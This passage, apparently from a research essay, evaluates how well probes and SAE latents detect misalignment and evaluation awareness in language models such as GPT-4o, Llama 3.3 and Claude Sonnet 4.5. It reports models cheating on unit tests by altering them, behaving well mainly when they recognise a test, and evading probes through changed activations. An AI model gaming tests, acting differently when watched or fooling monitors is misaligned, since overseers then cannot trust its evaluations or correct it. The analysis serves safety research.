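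This makes chance an unlikely explanation if the 17 models are independent, but they are only partly so. All of them started from GPT-4o, which also wrote the advice. Wang and colleagues attribute the similar levels of misalignment across the eight fields to the shared method of generating the data. If the advice models in each group behaved like a single model, the comparison would amount to two misaligned models and two aligned ones, and a meaningless latent would have a one-in-six chance of separating them.

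Steering with the latent induces misalignment in the original GPT-4o and suppresses it in the misaligned versions, which a meaningless latent would not do. The latent's activation also rose in the version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, though less than in the models trained on bad advice. The main misalignment measure had missed that version's deceptiveness. The latent therefore correctly indicated a kind of misbehaviour that had not been used to find it, although this evidence comes from only one kind of training data.

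The latent's rise at 5% bad data is harder to interpret. Models became measurably misaligned only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code they were trained on was bad. Wang and colleagues see the earlier rise as a possible early warning. But each mixture was used to train a separate model, so the 5% model was not an earlier stage of the 25% model. The latent may have detected a form of misalignment too rare for 44 prompts to reveal. Otherwise, a monitor with a threshold that low would raise a false alarm.

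Models fine-tuned on text written by people are the most difficult case for the latent, because some had moderate to high misalignment scores but low latent activity. Wang and colleagues argue that this is a different effect. They cite the link between misalignment scores and incoherence described earlier, and note that data with errors produced only slightly higher scores than good data. Among models below a limit on incoherence, misalignment was under 1%. This argument is reasonable because it doesn't rely on the latent. However, the researchers also cite the latent's low activity as a reason to think the effect is different. That reason can't support using the latent as a detector, because if low activity could show that a model isn't really misaligned, it would never count as a miss.

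The argument from incoherence also doesn't apply to a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained without safety data. This model sometimes recommended suicide to users who asked for help with ordinary problems, and it scored 7% for misalignment before any further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on harmless data written by people raised that score to as much as three times the original level, while its answers stayed coherent. The resulting model was dangerous, so a detector that didn't flag it would have been wrong.

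### Choosing among 480 probes

The next two studies concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Unlike the earlier proxies, it isn't harmful in itself. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of alignment.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 probes for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. The simplest dataset has 203 entries with questions such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. At each layer, its probe is the average activation on the answer "yes" minus the average on "no".

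To choose the best layer for each dataset, the researchers calculated every probe's AUROC on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which are labelled as coming from testing or deployment. The six selected probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829. These scores come from the same prompts used to choose the probes, so the winner's curse applies. The researchers also used these prompts to set the classification threshold.

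The resulting bias is probably small. If the 400 prompts were evenly split, the AUROC of a useless probe would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of 480 independent useless probes would score about 0.59. The probe from the simple questions scored 0.816. The top score of 0.829 is less trustworthy, because that probe was trained on 280 prompts from the same dataset. The study describes these as a 70% share, which implies a total of 400, so the 400 validation prompts may include them. Nguyen and colleagues were aware of the problem and also calculated results without this dataset.

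The simple-question probe was selected for further work because it generalised best to other data. In that data, the test prompts came from three benchmarks of mathematics, science and expert knowledge, and the deployment prompts came from instructions and real user conversations. Because performance on these sets influenced the choice of probe, they are not entirely held out either.

The probe clearly beat all three controls: a random direction at the chosen layer (AUROC 0.517) and classifiers that used only prompt length (0.584) or the number of special characters (0.598). But the random direction was not selected through the same search, so the best of 480 random directions would have been a fairer comparison. A classifier trained on the words of the prompts would also have been harder to beat. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the probe tended to label structured prompts as tests and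 misclassified user requests resembling benchmark mathematics. It may therefore detect resemblance to benchmark questions rather than whether the model represents the prompt as a test.

They then applied the probe to four datasets that other researchers use to test for deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one dataset as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the other three. They conclude that many deception tests look artificial to models. This finding would be useful even if the probe only detects style, because a model could recognise a test by the same style.

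Steering gave little support for a causal role. The researchers instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, while telling the model in a sentence that it was in deployment recovered 83%. SAE latents recovered up to 25%, but an unrelated latent for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy, which is a recovery of 21.9%. Much of the apparent success could therefore come from disrupting the model until it stopped following the instruction. Nguyen and colleagues also suspect that steering may only have added noise.

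The probe could still work as a detector despite the failure to steer, since a signal can predict something without causing it. But all the results come from one model, so they don't show how often such a probe would work in others.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer of the model and used it to compare an early snapshot from the later stages of training with the final model (*System Card*, 2025). On several sets of prompts that tempt a model to misbehave, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among the ten that rose most.

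The researchers selected 14 directions for steering:

- Four were features that had risen during training, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six more features came from what Anthropic calls ad hoc methods, such as inspecting which features were active when the model wrote that it was being tested.
- Four were differences between the activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

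The main experiment used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios where a model could benefit from doing something wrong. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and in over 80% of the scenarios it mentioned that it might be in a test. Steering it away from any of the 14 directions made it mention this less often. Steering away from some of them also led it to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% without steering.

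As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size as the chosen features. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen ones did, and they caused no misbehaviour in about 1,000 runs. So neither chance nor the strength of the steering alone is a good explanation for the 8% to 9% rate of misbehaviour. The control is weaker for the four directions from paired prompts, because Anthropic did not scale those to a common size. Anthropic also tuned the steering strength to maximise visible effects without making the answers incoherent.

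The controls were drawn from the whole SAE, so they can't show whether the labels mattered. The feature that rose second most on the honeypots was for refusals and cautious language by an AI. Steering away from it might also cause misbehaviour, for reasons unrelated to tests. Random features from the same top-ranked lists, like those Vetter and colleagues used, would have been a better comparison. Anthropic acknowledges a related possibility, that its directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but considers it less likely because neither the paired prompts nor the texts that activate the features refer to ethics.

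In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases), but it had no effect in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier snapshot of the model was more sensitive to steering than the final one. Anthropic concludes that the model's behaviour improved partly because of evaluation awareness and partly for other reasons.

Steering shows what happens when researchers suppress a feature, but a warning signal has to predict behaviour without intervention. To test this, Anthropic sampled the earlier snapshot ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. When the model did not mention a test, the four features that had risen during training distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. A monitor based on them would be nearly useless for single conversations. The experiments are good evidence that recognising tests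 affects this model's behaviour, but they cover only one training run, so they don't show whether the same features would matter in another.

### Eighteen indicators and the meaning of a label

Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, divide misalignment into 18 "misalignment indicators", smaller thought processes that can occur in several kinds of misbehaviour. They train linear probes to detect the indicators, using conversations from an automated pipeline, and validate the probes on other kinds of conversations: automated attempts to provoke misbehaviour, established misalignment benchmarks and natural harmless conversations. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 across five kinds of misbehaviour, matching a strong language model that judged the conversations, and had a low false positive rate on harmless conversations.

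Testing the probes on conversations from a different source is much better than holding back part of the training set, and a probe that detects style is less likely to succeed. But the AUROC measures how well the probes rank conversations, so it supports using them to monitor conversations more directly than it supports any claim that they can identify a misaligned model. Matching a judge that reads the text also leaves the most important use untested, since researchers want internal probes mainly for cases where the text looks innocent.

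*AgentDecept* recorded agents based on Google's Gemini, replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained and applied its probes there. The activations therefore show how GLM processes an account of Gemini's actions, and they contain nothing about Gemini's internal state beyond what the transcripts reveal. Of the 39 deceptive transcripts, 37 were falsified reports, so the evaluation provides very little evidence about concealment.

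Testing probes on labelled examples can also mislead. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes on a 70-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues tested probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on statements that were false or sounded deceptive but involved no attempt to deceive. In these, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving wrong answers, speaking as a medieval peasant, or translating a deceptive line that somebody else had written. The probes often flagged these statements as deceptive, so high scores on one set of labelled examples did not show that they could detect an intention to deceive.

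Gupta and colleagues also audited DeceptionBench, a benchmark whose creators reported 97.1% agreement with human judges. But 18% of the scenarios lacked the information needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. A proxy that matched such labels perfectly would also reproduce their errors.

### What it means to pass a test

Even an accurate test can be misleading if most models are of one kind. Suppose only 10% of models are aligned, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass, so only half of the 180 models that pass are aligned.

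The arithmetic is the same as for the share of false findings in a search for latents. The table shows the results for several shares of aligned models.

| Aligned before the test | Aligned among models that pass | Misaligned among models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 8% |

Nobody knows which row applies to future models, and people who disagree can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult will think a model that passes is as likely to be misaligned as not, while someone who thinks misalignment is rare will expect most alarms to be false.

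A 90% detection rate is also hard to establish with few models. If a test catches all six of the misaligned models available, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61% (at 95% confidence, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05). In the example with 10% aligned models, 39% of the misaligned ones might then pass, and only 22% of passing models would be aligned even if every aligned model passed. At the same confidence, showing a detection rate of at least 90% requires catching 29 misaligned models out of 29, and showing a false alarm rate below 1% requires clearing 299 aligned models without an error. These numbers are valid only if the models are a random sample of those the test will later be used on, and model organisms are not such a sample.

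### Training against a proxy

A pass is evidence of alignment only because misaligned models pass less often than aligned ones. In the example above, an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one (0.9/0.1). If a developer trains models to pass, the misaligned ones may learn to do so without becoming aligned. If they then pass half the time, an aligned model is only 1.8 times as likely to pass (0.9/0.5), and the share of passing models that are aligned falls from 50% to 17%.

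Training can lower an internal proxy, such as a probe's "deception" score, either by making the model less deceptive or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects the deception. The second may be easy, because a probe reads a single direction and a model has many others. Nguyen and colleagues cite the discovery of more than 800 perpendicular directions that all make a model write code when used for steering. They also cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which altered activations evaded safety probes while the harmful output stayed the same.

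A developer can end up selecting a misaligned model that passes without training on the score directly. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing, and the developer tests ten slightly different versions and keeps one that passes. If the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one version passes. Choosing between training methods by their scores has the same effect, but more slowly.

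OpenAI's experiments on reward hacking give a behavioural example, in which passing unit tests was a proxy for writing correct code. Wang and colleagues describe a model from the o3-mini family trained with a grader that did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while the same training with a stricter grader kept cheating near zero. A high score from the weaker grader therefore no longer indicated correct code.

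Anthropic notes that the 100 honeypots used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resemble scenarios it used in training the model. A score of zero on them could mean that the model learned to behave well, that it learned to recognise such scenarios, or both. The steering experiments suggest both, so the score alone would have given too favourable an impression.

A developer who finds a misaligned model has to do something about it, so ignoring a warning sign is not a good alternative. A compromise is to use some proxies for training and keep others only for testing. If training lowers both a targeted proxy and a reserved one, that is better evidence of real improvement than a drop in the targeted proxy alone. The reserved proxy can still lose its value if it relies on similar activations. In the result by Taufeeque and colleagues mentioned earlier, deception probes became worse than guessing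 after training that had never targeted them.

### Model organisms and natural misalignment

All of these calculations need models known to be aligned or misaligned, and for now most of the known misaligned models are model organisms. These are useful because researchers know what the training added and can make more of them. Researchers can also produce matched aligned versions, which would be impossible for a misaligned model discovered by accident.

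The main doubt is whether these models resemble models that become misaligned without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the misbehaviour in advance. They also compared models before and after brief fine-tuning on narrow data, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest internal changes. After months of varied training, it could be one small change among thousands.

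Model organisms also resemble each other. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues reduced misalignment in many emergently misaligned models by removing a direction found in a different one. This similarity helps anyone who wants a general detector, but it also means that ten such models may provide little more evidence than one, because they could all share the same mechanism. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* cites a finding that misaligned models converge on detectable representations specifically when there is internal conflict. A model that has fully adopted a harmful aim might have no such conflict, and a probe validated only on conflicted models could miss it.

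Even the labels of model organisms are uncertain. Gupta and colleagues' grader flagged other harmless models besides the one with unpopular aesthetic preferences. It scored 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on innocuous texts with scatological themes. A researcher who counted these models as misaligned would be looking for a proxy for unusual training data rather than misalignment.

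Blind audits partly address the objection that researchers already know what to look for. One group trains a model with a hidden flaw, and another has to find it without being told what it is. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 challenge of this kind by Marks and colleagues, in which some teams used SAEs to discover an unknown problematic behaviour and trace it to the training data. This is a much more realistic test than ranking latents by a behaviour already measured. But it tests everything a team does, including reading transcripts and searching the training data, so a success is not direct evidence for any particular latent. Also, when several teams examine the same model, their results are still evidence about only one model.

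An audit used to validate a proxy should include aligned models, because a team that knows every model is flawed cannot raise a false alarm. For example, an auditor could receive twelve models, six of them misaligned in different ways, and have to identify those six using a scoring rule fixed in advance. Random guessing would succeed one time in 924. That calculation is fully justified here because the organisers can assign the models to positions at random and the auditor tests one rule instead of 1,000. The organisers would have to vary the base models and kinds of training, and give the aligned models harmless fine-tuning on equally unusual data. Otherwise, the auditor could succeed by detecting how the models were made.

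Blind audits still use deliberately planted flaws. Flaws also arise naturally, as when OpenAI's model without safety training recommended suicide, which the researchers had not expected. Developers could keep a fixed set of proxies and thresholds and apply it to each such case they discover, along with comparable models that don't have the problem. If each case came with nine comparable models, a meaningless proxy would have a one in ten chance of ranking the misaligned model highest. The chance of it doing so in four unrelated cases would be 1 in 10,000, so that result would be convincing for a proxy chosen beforehand, but not for the best of 1,000 proxies.
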